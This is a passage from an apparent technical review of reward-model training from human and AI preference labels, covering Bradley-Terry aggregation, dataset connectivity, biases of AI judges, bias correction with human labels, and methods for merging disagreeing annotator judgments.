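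This happens because b wins 70 per cent of its comparisons overall and a wins only 60. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against a pool, provided that every response can have its own score and builders draw pairs independently from that pool. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that training also combines judges' preferences this way when the data do not record how the judges differ. The rule favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over responses that a majority likes best.

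Near-duplicates in the pool therefore affect the scores. In the example, a second response almost identical to c would give b another easy win and widen b's lead over a. This problem is realistic because language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard training is not robust to such additions and proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. In their small case study of one prompt, with language models as judges, near-duplicates changed the standard model's rewards much more than the weighted model's. The weighting method still requires someone to decide which responses count as similar.

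The examples so far give each response its own score. In a real reward model, the same network weights produce every score, so the distribution of comparisons can affect the learned rewards in another way. For example, a very simple reward model might detect only which response is longer. In one kind of pair, 80 per cent of judges prefer the longer response, and in another kind everyone prefers the shorter one. If the first kind makes up three-quarters of the dataset, longer responses win 60 per cent of the time, so the model learns to favour them and misranks the unanimous pairs. If the two kinds are equally common, longer responses win only 40 per cent of the time, so the model learns to favour shorter ones.

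Actual reward models can detect much more than length, so the effect should usually be weaker, but in principle it can still occur. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that a reward model with a linear scoring layer on fixed features can rank two responses against the judges' unanimous view. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer models.

### Margin and connectivity

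The learned scores also contain estimation error when the number of pairs is limited. Pukdee and colleagues identify the margin and connectivity as two quantities that determine how much harm this error does.

In the formulas below, Δᵣ(x; y, y′) is the margin r(x, y) − r(x, y′). An error of 0.5 in the estimated margin can reverse the order of two responses if the true margin is 0.1, but not if it is 0.8. Clear preferences are therefore easier to learn from few examples.

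Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter on the test set. In the simplest failure, a dataset has four responses but compares only a with b and c with d. Adding 5 to the scores of both a and b changes no prediction on the training data, so the data don't determine the score difference between a and c, however many comparisons of these two pairs the builders collect.

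The general definition covers less extreme cases:

λ(P, Q; H) = smallest value over f, g in H of E_P̃[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_Q[(Δf − Δg)²]

H is the set of all score functions the reward model can represent, and Q is the distribution of test pairs. For any two functions in H, the formula divides how much their margins differ on the training comparisons by how much they differ on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest of these ratios. If it is close to zero, some two functions have almost the same margins on the training comparisons but very different margins on the test pairs.

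Consider the case of four responses, a, b, c and d, with a test that covers all six pairs equally. If the training data compares only a with b and c with d, the connectivity is 0. Adding comparisons of b with c links the responses in a chain and raises the connectivity to 0.29 if the three pairs are equally common. If the training data covers all six pairs equally, the connectivity is 1, as it is whenever the training and test distributions match.

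The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Acc_Q(r̂) ≥ sup over k > 0 of [ Pr_Q(|Δ_r*| ≥ k) − D · Comp(H, δ) / (k² λ) ]

Here r̂ is the learned reward, r* is the target reward and D is a constant. Comp is a complexity term that grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of training pairs increases. The first part of the bound is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least k. The second part, a penalty for estimation error, rises as connectivity falls. One may choose the threshold k that gives the best guarantee. If 90 per cent of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5 and the penalty at this threshold is 15 points, accuracy is at least 75 per cent. Halving the connectivity doubles the penalty and lowers the guarantee at the same threshold to 60 per cent.

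Nobody can calculate the guarantee for a real dataset, because the constant and the true margins are unknown. The guarantee also covers the worst case, so a poorly connected dataset may still produce an accurate reward model. It assumes that the training preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are the target scores.

Pukdee and colleagues ran synthetic experiments, in which they knew the true scores, and the results broadly supported the theory. They used 16 items and varied how strongly the rejected items leaned toward low or high scores. Connectivity was highest when the rejected items leaned little or not at all, and it fell to almost nothing at either extreme. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. When they increased connectivity, accuracy improved only where the margins were already large enough.

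### The test on four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then tested the theory on HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback. They took 10,000 pairs from each dataset and used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to convert every response into a list of numbers (an embedding). They kept that model frozen and trained only a linear layer on top to produce the score. They evaluated all the reward models on the same UltraFeedback test set, which they had relabelled with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They report averages over five random seeds, with standard errors for accuracy.

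| Training dataset | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% (± 0.1) |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% (± 0.2) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% (± 0.5) |
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% (± 0.3) |

The spread of eight points is large for models that differ only in their training data. Margins alone cannot explain it, since SHP has the smallest margin and comes second. SHP's high connectivity may explain its rank. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have much lower connectivity, which the researchers attribute to the datasets' emphasis on safety, while the test covers more general requests. UltraFeedback comes first, with less connectivity than SHP but larger margins.

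This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither connectivity nor margin alone puts the four datasets in the right order, and with only four datasets, it is easy to find an explanation that fits using both. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet it scored 0.8 points higher, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance. The standard errors reflect only variation between random seeds, so they don't show how a fifth dataset would behave.

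The bound uses the true margins on the test pairs, but the table reports learned margins, which are a poor substitute. The learned margins are suspiciously large. If they are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a margin of 8.83 corresponds to a probability above 0.999, yet the reward models were right only about 80% of the time or less. The margins probably reflect overconfidence as much as clear preferences.

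UltraFeedback supplied both the training and test pairs, so its connectivity should be close to 1, but the estimate is below 0.001 and lower than SHP's. Sampling error may be partly responsible, because the measure depends on the single worst direction in embeddings with thousands of dimensions. The estimates may still be useful for comparing datasets, but their absolute size means little.

The most serious problem is that the four datasets may reflect different standards for a good response. Reddit users voted on SHP's responses, crowdworkers judged HH-RLHF's and GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback's, while the test measures agreement with Skywork's reward model. HH-RLHF could do badly because its crowdworkers' judgments differ from those of Skywork's model, which has nothing to do with connectivity. UltraFeedback has the advantage that its prompts and responses match the test's, and GPT-4's judgments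 may also be closer to those of Skywork's model. Researchers could separate these causes by relabelling all four training sets with Skywork's model. Any remaining differences would then come from the prompts and comparisons. They could also use each of the other three datasets as the test set, to see whether connectivity still predicts which training set does best.

### Predictions for replications

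The theory is about datasets, but it also has consequences for claims that one training method beats another. The table lists the main consequences, which are inferred from the results above and mostly still need testing.

| Change in the dataset | Expected effect on scores and accuracy | Expected effect on the order of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairs in other proportions, with ample data and preferences that fit the model | None | None |
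| Judges agree less, by the same factor on every pair | Margins shrink; accuracy falls, mainly in small datasets | None |
| Same preferences but other pairs, where no scores fit | Scores shift and some responses change places | None, if the methods use the same loss and network |
| Fewer comparisons of the kind that the test contains | Accuracy falls | Flexible models lose more than simple ones |
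| More near-duplicate responses | Scores shift | Methods that give duplicates less weight gain |
| More cycles | Predicted probabilities get worse | Methods that can represent cycles gain |

The second row is the easiest to mistake for a failed replication. If agreement on a typical pair falls from 80 to 65 per cent, the true margin falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Every method will look worse, and the gap between two methods may shrink, but the better one should still score higher. This prediction doesn't cover methods designed for noisy labels, which may gain when judges disagree more.

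Connectivity is the lowest ratio among all the score functions a model can represent. A more flexible model can represent more functions, so its connectivity can only be lower or the same. A linear layer on frozen embeddings might therefore beat a fully trained network on a dataset that is poorly connected to the test, and lose to it on a well-connected one. The four-dataset experiment could not check this because it used a linear layer throughout.

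Preference cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, offer the clearest test of whether a method's advantage depends on the dataset. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes general preference models, which can represent cycles because they score two responses together rather than separately. If this ability is what makes them better, their advantage should appear on datasets where several judges compare three or more responses directly, and disappear on datasets built from a single set of ratings. An equal advantage on both kinds of dataset would suggest that it comes from something else about the method.

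The theory also predicts that the best way to build pairs depends on how many labels a team can collect. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N increases the margins but concentrates the comparisons on a few extreme responses, which reduces connectivity. A larger N should therefore help when labels are scarce and lose its advantage as the dataset grows. Pukdee and colleagues found this pattern in synthetic data, where N = 2 eventually beat N = 8 by up to 10 per cent. With UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N also helped on small datasets, and 2,048 pairs built with N = 16 matched 8,192 pairs built with N = 2. But as the data grew, smaller values of N only matched the larger ones and never beat them. The researchers suggest that connectivity matters less on this test because the test doesn't cover all pairs of responses evenly.

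The follow-up also tested whether the best pool of responses depends on the task. The researchers kept N at 4 and made responses in a chosen range of quality more or less common. Adding high-scoring responses reduced accuracy on all three datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved on PKU-SafeRLHF with more low-scoring responses, on GSM8K with fewer middling ones, and on UltraFeedback with fewer in the middle and upper range. All three results are consistent with the theory, under which more responses should be placed between those that the test compares. However, the recommendation for mathematics had been to include many nearly correct solutions, and the researchers explained the benefit of removing middling responses only by looking at where the scores in their pool lay.

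## How the source of the labels changes results

The four datasets that Pukdee and colleagues compared differed in both judges and connectivity, so their effects were hard to separate. Replications usually have the same problem because they change the label source along with everything else. The effect of changing only the judges depends largely on whether their errors are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

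The natural standard for judging errors in preference labels is p, the share of the relevant people who prefer response 1. An error is random if it is unrelated to the responses' content, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button, and systematic if it depends on that content, as when a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers.

If a fraction ε of the labels flip at random, the share of labels favouring response 1 becomes

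1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

If the true preference for one kind of response is 80 per cent and one label in five is flipped at random, the dataset will show a preference of 68 per cent. The majority choice stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but every effect shrinks. At the same error rate, a 60 to 40 preference for shorter answers would appear as 56 to 44, and a researcher would need almost three times as many pairs to detect it. Random error in a new dataset can therefore make a true finding look weak or absent, but is unlikely to reverse it.

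Random flips also make the Bradley-Terry model fit slightly worse. In the earlier example, the three responses had odds of 2, 3 and 6 to 1, which fit the model exactly because 2 times 3 is 6. If a quarter of the labels flip, the odds become 1.4, 1.67 and 2.11, but 1.4 times 1.67 is 2.33. No scores then fit all three pairs, so the learned scores depend a little on how often each pair appears.

Systematic errors in the labels can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose that in half of all pairs one response is clearly better, and in the other half the two are equally good and people split evenly. An AI judge picks the longer response in 70 per cent of the equal pairs. Reward models trained with method A learn this bias, while those trained with method B ignore length. Both kinds of model get 90 per cent of the clear pairs right.

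| Test labels | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| From the same AI judge | 80% | 70% |
| From people | 70% | 70% |

Method A's ten-point lead comes entirely from an error that the training and test labels share. The lead would recur on all datasets that this judge labelled, even if different teams built them.

### Who judges what

The table sets out six label sources. The errors listed are the likely ones, and their size varies from dataset to dataset.

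| Label source | Task | Instructions | Likely random errors | Likely systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Compare or rate answers, often to other people's prompts | The builder's guidelines | Haste, fatigue, guesses on hard topics | Trust in confident answers that they can't check |
| Experts | Compare answers in their own field | Guidelines or a rubric | Occasional slips | Habits of the profession |
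| Users | Pick the better answer to their own prompt | Almost none | Careless clicks | Personal taste; votes meant to promote one model |
| Community voters | Vote on single comments | The forum's customs | Few votes on obscure posts | Jokes, timing, popular opinions |
| AI judges | Compare two answers or rate each one | A written prompt | Variation between runs | Length; resemblance to the judge's own writing |
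| Reward models | Score each answer | None | Practically none | Whatever they learned from their own training labels |

Community votes are the least direct of these label sources. SHP pairs separate Reddit comments afterwards using their vote totals, so Reddit users never saw the pairs. An early comment collects more votes because it is visible for longer, so SHP includes only pairs in which the preferred comment was not written first.

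The same bias can be random or systematic depending on how a team collects the labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases of AI judges: toward longer answers, toward answers from models like themselves, and toward whichever answer comes first. If the team shuffles the order of the answers, the bias toward the first one favors good and bad answers equally often and acts as random error, but shuffling does not affect the bias toward longer answers.

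Reward models are the opposite extreme from careless users. They give the same answer the same score every time, so their labels look very clean. Collecting more of them removes none of the error, because all of it is systematic. (ArmoRM's overrating of a weak Llama model is an example.)

### Users who don't pay attention

Users know best what they meant by their own prompts, but nobody pays them to judge carefully. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that the usual checks on annotators don't work on users. A platform can't insert a question with a known answer, because users write the prompts, and it can't make them judge the same pair twice.

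Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1:

P(user picks response 1) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

The user chooses at random when η = 0 and as a careful judge would when η = 1. The formula is the same as the one for random flips, with η in place of 1 − 2ε.

To estimate η without knowing the right answers, the researchers have two different language models write the two responses in each comparison. Suppose careful judges prefer model A's answer 74 per cent of the time. A fully attentive user should then pick A in about 74 per cent of comparisons, and a user with η = 0.2 in about 55 per cent. Chance moves the rate by about seven points over 50 comparisons, so the rates for the two kinds of user overlap somewhat. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's η and re-estimating how η varies across all users. The platform can then drop the users with the lowest estimates.

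A user's choices alone don't show how attentive the user is. Someone who picks model A 60 per cent of the time might be fully attentive, if careful judges also prefer A 60 per cent of the time, or barely attentive (η = 0.2), if careful judges always prefer A. The method therefore needs an outside estimate of how often A is really better. Cai and Li suggest using a few tens of careful labels to get this estimate, and in most of their analysis they assume that the rate is known and the same for every user.

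The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Each user chose the response preferred by a Skywork reward model with probability η, and otherwise chose at random. The researchers then trained language models on these labels with DPO. Keeping only the 80 per cent of users whom the method estimated to be most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the untrained one by between 1 and 6 points, depending on the prompts and the mix of users. When the same language model wrote both responses, this filtering did not improve the win rate, although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have added 8 points.

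All the errors in this experiment are random by construction, but real users may also disagree with the majority for good reasons. Someone who likes short answers might carefully pick the weaker model 60 per cent of the time, and because η can't fall below zero, the method would class this person as careless. A filter meant to remove random error would then remove a minority's taste, and a replication on the filtered data would overstate how much users agree. Similarly, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models predicted the less educated participants in Community Alignment poorly. Those participants may have judged carelessly or wanted something different, and we can't tell which from the poor predictions alone.

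### An AI judge on Arena's pairs

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, compared users' votes with an AI judge's labels on data from a single website, Chatbot Arena. Four of the seven authors work at Arena, which runs the site. They took two of its public releases, dropped ties and multi-turn conversations, and kept 155,577 pairs of responses. They then had Gemini 3 Flash pick the better response in each pair. They prompted it to take the user's perspective and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, detail and, where relevant, creativity. Gemini's choice matched the user's in 68.12 per cent of pairs, so the new labels reversed nearly 50,000 of the old ones.

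This match rate doesn't show how well Gemini judges responses, because users make mistakes too. If users pick the response most people would prefer in 70 per cent of pairs, Gemini does so in 95 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, they match in 68 per cent of pairs. With unrelated errors, they also match in 68 per cent if users are right in 85 per cent of pairs and Gemini is right in 76 per cent.

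Driss and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, as a reward model on 45,000 pairs with users' votes, on 110,000 other pairs with Gemini's labels, and on both sets together. They tested the resulting models on Expert, a set of 547 Arena votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts. Training on the users' votes alone gave the lowest test loss. Training on Gemini's labels alone did poorly despite the larger number of pairs, and training on the mixture fell between the two.

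The researchers mainly studied a way to weight the training data. They held back a small target set of 3,000 Expert votes and calculated how the loss on it would change if each training pair counted slightly more. They then raised the weights of helpful pairs, lowered those of harmful ones, and repeated the process. With learned weights, the results from Gemini's labels came much closer to those from the votes, and the mixture beat both. The method also largely undid the damage from adding 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The weights of those votes fell during training.

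Random errors in Gemini's labels could produce the same ranking as systematic ones. If the labels were users' votes with 32 per cent flipped at random, each would carry about 13 per cent as much information as a vote, at least for close preferences. The 110,000 labels would then be equivalent to about 14,000 votes, far fewer than 45,000. Training on increasing numbers of AI labels would help to distinguish random from systematic error. Accuracy on the users' votes should keep rising toward the level reached by training on votes if the errors are random, but level off lower if they are systematic.

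The comparison also favours the votes in two ways. First, the Expert test consists of Arena votes, so any habits that Arena's users share, good or bad, count as correct. Second, test loss penalises overconfidence as well as wrong choices. If Gemini is more consistent than users, a reward model trained on its labels will learn larger margins, and each disagreement with a noisy vote will add more to the loss. Accuracy on the same test would be a useful check because it ignores the size of the margins.

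The labels in the second target, STEM, come from a different source than those in the training data. STEM contains 6,796 test pairs in science, mathematics and coding. Some were labeled by annotators with a relevant degree or software engineering experience, and in others the preferred answer is the mathematically correct one. A reward model trained on the votes of all 155,577 users had a test loss of 0.663, compared with 0.693 for giving every pair even odds. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557, still using only Arena votes. The votes therefore contained a good deal of information about what experts prefer, which equal weighting had obscured. It is unclear how much of the equally weighted model's high loss came from the change in judges, because STEM also differs from Arena in subject matter.

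Weights learned on the small model also helped larger reward models, up to 7 billion parameters, on the STEM test, so the benefit of weighting is less likely to be limited to very small models. However, the comparison of votes with Gemini's labels is based mainly on the small model.

### When AI judges agree with each other

Some builders check an AI judge by comparing it with other AI judges. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this thoroughly in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They gave four language models 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, with passages that only sometimes contained the answer. An AI judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each of the 2,400 responses for whether it attempted an answer and, if so, whether the passages supported it and whether it was correct and complete. A fixed rule turned these labels into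 1,220 preference pairs. For example, if the passages lacked the answer, the preferred response was one that declined to give one.

Franzone and colleagues then had three other AI judges relabel all 2,400 responses and rebuilt the pairs by the same rule. The new labels kept the direction of 1,119 pairs (91.7 per cent) and reversed 15 (1.2 per cent). The other 86 presumably became ties.

These figures mostly reflect an easy question. In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, the preference depended on whether each response answered or declined, which any competent reader can see, and 99.8 per cent of those pairs kept their direction. By subtraction, about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62 per cent) kept theirs. In those 263 pairs, the preference depended on support, correctness or completeness, which a judge needs legal understanding to assess.

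The judges' agreement on individual responses shows a similar pattern. They agreed 84.3 per cent of the time on whether the passages supported an answer, but chance alone would have produced 74.7 per cent agreement because they rated most answers as fully supported. Fleiss' kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, was (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7), or 0.38. It was 0.77 for correctness and 0.72 for completeness.

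AI judges could agree perfectly with one another and still disagree with people. If two judges match on 92 per cent of pairs and their errors are unrelated and equally common, each is wrong about 4 per cent of the time. This calculation fails if their errors are related, which they may be, because AI judges have learned from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's output. If every judge preferred a fluent answer to a correct but clumsy one in a fifth of all pairs, they would agree on all of those pairs and be wrong each time. Comparing judges with one another therefore can't reveal the errors they share, which are the most dangerous ones for a replication.

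Franzone and colleagues accept this point and call for legal experts to check a sample. But the judges had more than taste to guide them, because experts wrote the questions and reference answers, and the judges decided whether each response was correct by comparing it with the reference. Most builders of general chat datasets have no such reference answers.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

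Adding some human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset reduces a systematic error but does not remove it. Suppose people are indifferent to length and an AI judge picks the longer response 70 per cent of the time. If 45,000 human labels were mixed with 110,000 AI labels, the proportions Driss and colleagues used, the longer response would still win 64 per cent of the time. Xia and colleagues instead use human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it.

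In their setup, g is the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 for a given prompt, and g̃ is the probability that the AI judge does. The judge is biased wherever the two differ. There are N pairs with only an AI label Ẑ, and a smaller number n with a human label Z, which the AI judge also labels. The corrected loss is

(1/N) Σ ℓ(Ẑᵢ) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓ(Ẑᵢ) − ℓ(Zᵢ)]

where ℓ is the loss for one pair. The first sum runs over the AI-labelled pairs, and the second over the pairs with both labels. The weight w allows for the two sets having responses from different language models. It is the probability of the two responses under the model behind the AI-labelled set, divided by their probability under the model behind the human-labelled set.

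Xia and colleagues wrote their correction formula for DPO, but the standard reward-model loss has the same form. With that loss, the term in brackets is zero where the two labels agree and plus or minus the margin where they disagree. In the earlier example, the margin was 0.8 and the losses were 0.37 and 1.17, which differ by 0.8.

For example, take the judge that favours length and a reward model that scores every longer response 0.8 higher. The model's average loss on the AI labels is 0.61, better than the 0.69 it would get by ignoring length, so training on them would favour longer answers. On the human labels, its loss is 0.77. The correction adds the 0.16 difference to the AI-label loss, and a model trained on the corrected loss learns to ignore length, as people do.

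The corrected loss can do better than training on the human labels alone because it needs them only to estimate how the AI labels differ from them, which is easier if the AI judge is usually right. Xia and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained language model falls short of the best one. The part of the limit due to scarce human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree and n is the number of human labels. At a disagreement rate of 10 per cent, the human labels are about as useful as ten times as many used alone, and at Gemini's 32 per cent on Arena, about three times as many.

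The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The Bradley-Terry model holds, and the language model can represent the true reward.
- The class of models under consideration is not too flexible.
- The human-labelled set covers the kinds of response that appear in the AI-labelled set. No weight can make up for responses that people never saw.
- The AI judge and people rarely disagree. This is harder to satisfy than it looks, because on a pair that splits people 60 to 40, even a perfect judge disagrees with a randomly chosen person at least 40 per cent of the time.

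The formula also requires both sets to have the same mix of prompts, because the weight adjusts for different responses but not for different prompts. And it requires the human labels to come from the people whose preferences matter. A team that corrects its AI labels with HH-RLHF will get the preferences of HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, including their systematic errors.

Xia and colleagues also offer a version that estimates preference probabilities directly, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Its remaining bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the judge's probabilities and one in the estimated probabilities of the responses, so the bias is small if either error is small.

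The experiments are less convincing than the theory. In most of them, the "biased" labels are true labels with 40 per cent flipped at random, which is the milder kind of error. A more realistic test used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the biased judge and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, in place of people. The two agreed on 62 per cent of pairs. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 72.3 per cent of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, compared with 79.1 per cent for the corrected version and 83.7 per cent for training entirely on the larger model's labels. The larger model also judged these comparisons, so the test shows that the correction can recover one AI judge's preferences from another's. A later experiment used Qwen3-30B as the low-quality judge and another model in place of people. None of the main experiments corrects a real AI judge's labels toward the preferences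 of real people.

Another approach is to choose between a human and an AI judge for each pair. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) trained a model to predict which pairs gain most from a human label and sent the rest to an AI judge. The resulting mixtures produced better reward models on RewardBench than human or AI labels alone. This agrees with Driss and colleagues' finding on Arena votes, even though the two studies used different data, judges and tests. In both studies, however, the researchers chose or weighted the labels to suit a target, so neither supports mixing human and AI labels arbitrarily.

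### Changing only the labeller

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a label source is to keep the prompts and responses fixed and collect new labels. Driss and colleagues came close by drawing their human and AI training sets from one pool, with about 77,000 pairs in each set in one comparison, but the two sets never contained the same pairs. Since Gemini labelled all 155,577 pairs, anyone with both sets of labels could train on the same pairs twice, once with the human labels and once with Gemini's.

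To check whether method A beats method B, a researcher would train a reward model with each method on each set of labels, then test every model on held-out labels from both sources. These invented results show how to read the outcome.

| A's gain over B, in points | Tested on human labels | Tested on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 3 | 2 |
| Trained on AI labels | 0 | 6 |

A researcher who used only AI labels would have reported a gain of six points, but the gain in the adjacent cell is zero, so none of it carries over to people's judgments. Method A has a real advantage only when it trains on human labels. If the gain had been about three points in all four cells, the label source would not moderate this finding.

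A comparison of human and AI labels needs a baseline, because two groups of people would also disagree. Researchers should collect a second set of labels from the same human source and measure how much the results change between the two human sets. Only a change larger than that can be attributed to the AI judge. The people and the AI judge should also get the same instructions, since a prompt that asks for "depth and detail" may make the judge prefer longer responses when it otherwise wouldn't.

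When two sources of labels are compared, the choice of pairs should not depend on the labels from one of them. Driss and colleagues dropped the pairs that users had called ties and did not let Gemini declare ties, so only pairs on which a user had a definite preference remained. Keeping all the pairs and letting both sources declare ties would be fairer.

Relabelling can't reveal faults in the responses themselves. In the legal dataset, responses that decline to answer average about 11 tokens, while the attempted answers paired with them average about 100. A reward model can exploit this difference in length no matter who labels the pairs.

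Researchers could run part of this test with existing data. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair of responses. Training one reward model on the crowdworkers' labels and another on the experts' would compare the two sources on identical prompts and responses. Disagreement between the two crowdworkers, and between the two experts, would serve as the baseline.

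## How disagreeing judgments are merged into one label

When several people judge the same pair of responses, they often disagree, but standard reward-model training uses one winner per pair. The collapse method merges their judgments into one label. It is usually a few lines of code, described in one sentence of the paper, but it can determine which response wins, whether the pair stays in the dataset and how large a margin the reward model learns. Two datasets built from the same judgments can therefore produce reward models that score responses differently.

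### Six rules applied to one pair

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour B. Their ratings are +1, +1, +1, −3 and −3, so three slightly prefer B and two strongly prefer A.

| Collapse method | How it works | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Count the annotators on each side | B wins, 3 to 2 |
| Mean rating | Average the ratings and take the sign | A wins, with a mean of −0.6 |
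| One random annotator | Draw one judgment and ignore the rest | B with probability 0.6, A with 0.4 |
| Every judgment kept | Make each judgment a separate training example | Three examples for B, two for A |
| Soft label | Record the share who prefer B | 0.6 |
| Dropping disputed pairs | Keep a pair only if everyone agrees | The pair disappears |

A milder filter drops only ties, and it would keep this pair.

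Majority vote and mean rating produce opposite winners because only the mean reflects how strong each preference is. The mean seems right if the two people who chose −3 had spotted a dangerous error in B, but wrong if they use the ends of the scale more freely than their colleagues, because that habit would give them extra influence over every label.

A soft label needs a slightly different loss. If q is the share of annotators who prefer B, and m is B's score minus A's, the loss is

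loss = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m))

The loss is lowest at a margin of m = log(q / (1 − q)), which for q = 0.6 is log 1.5, or 0.41. A hard label, meaning a plain win or loss, sets q to 1 for the winner. No finite margin minimizes the loss in that case, so every training step on that pair pushes the margin up. At a margin of 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69. Training on the soft label of 0.6 narrows the margin with a gradient of 0.09, while training on the hard label widens it with a gradient of 0.31.

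With the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping every judgment as a separate example is almost the same as using soft labels. Three examples for B and two for A have a total loss exactly five times that of one example with a soft label of 0.6 for B. The main difference is that pairs with more judgments get more weight. Using one randomly chosen judgment gives the same loss as the soft label on average, but with more noise, because it throws away the other four judgments.

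### What the rule does to margins

The same pair rarely appears in two datasets, so a reward model learns from many similar pairs. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of response to another, and dataset builders draw annotators at random from this population. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from ample data.

| Collapse method | Pairs kept | Labels favouring the preferred kind | Learned margin |
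|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator, every judgment or soft label | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Only unanimous pairs, five annotators | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

With 101 annotators, the majority would choose the same response about 98 per cent of the time. The margin a reward model learns from majority votes therefore depends on the number of annotators as well as how strong the preference is. HH-RLHF has one judgment per pair, so a reward model trained on it should learn smaller margins than one trained on majority labels from the same people.

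The unanimity filter raises the odds to the power of the number of annotators, so with five annotators it multiplies every margin by five. Scores that fitted the Bradley-Terry model before filtering still fit afterwards. But the filter also changes the mix of pairs in the dataset, because it keeps 59 per cent of the pairs on which people split 90 to 10 and only 9 per cent of those split 60 to 40.

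Majority voting keeps all the pairs but distorts the odds. In the earlier example, odds of 2, 3 and 6 to 1 fitted the model exactly because 2 times 3 is 6. Taking the majority vote of three annotators changes these odds to 2.86, 5.40 and 17.05 to 1. No set of scores fits all three pairs exactly, because 2.86 times 5.40 is only 15.4.

The collapse method can reverse the bias a reward model learns. If 80 per cent of people prefer the longer response in 55 per cent of the pairs, and everyone prefers the shorter one in the rest, the result for the earlier model that detects only length depends on how the labels are merged. With soft labels, longer responses win 44 per cent of the time overall, so the model learns to favour shorter ones. With a majority vote of five people, longer responses win 94 per cent of the divided pairs and 52 per cent overall, so the model learns to favour longer ones.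 As before, the effect should be weaker in a real reward model.

### The rules behind the released labels

Dataset builders who collect several judgments per pair seldom publish them in their original form. The rules below for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and MultiPref's binary version are the commonly quoted ones, and researchers should check them against the files they download.

| Dataset | Judgments collected | Released label |
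|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, ratings | 3 to 5 ratings of each response on a five-point scale | Average rating of each response, without the most disputed samples |
| HelpSteer2, comparisons | Several direct comparisons from −3 to +3 | Mean of the three most similar judgments, rounded |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 to 5 direct comparisons from −3 to +3 | Mean of the three most similar judgments, rounded |
| MultiPref | Four comparisons, marked as clear, slight or tie | All four judgments, and a binary version by majority vote |

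In the five-rating example, the three most similar judgments are all +1. If the pair passed any filter for disagreement, its released label would be +1 for B and would not reflect the two strong objections. Released labels can therefore make annotators seem to agree more than they did.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained and released the individual judgments for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, because the public versions had contained only merged labels. They also restored the disputed samples that HelpSteer2's builders had left out, which increased that dataset from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000.

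Researchers who start from the individual judgments still have to decide how to count them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side. If two MultiPref annotators prefer B, one prefers A and one declares a tie, B gets a soft label of 0.625. Halpern and colleagues leave out ties, which would give 0.67. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues work out each annotator's preference from separate ratings of the two responses, while Fang and colleagues use the direct comparisons, so the two studies measure different quantities when they report disagreement on that dataset.

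### Why annotators disagree

Choosing a single winner is easiest to defend if most disagreement is random error. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on data and reward models from 2024. They called a pair disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's were disputed. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

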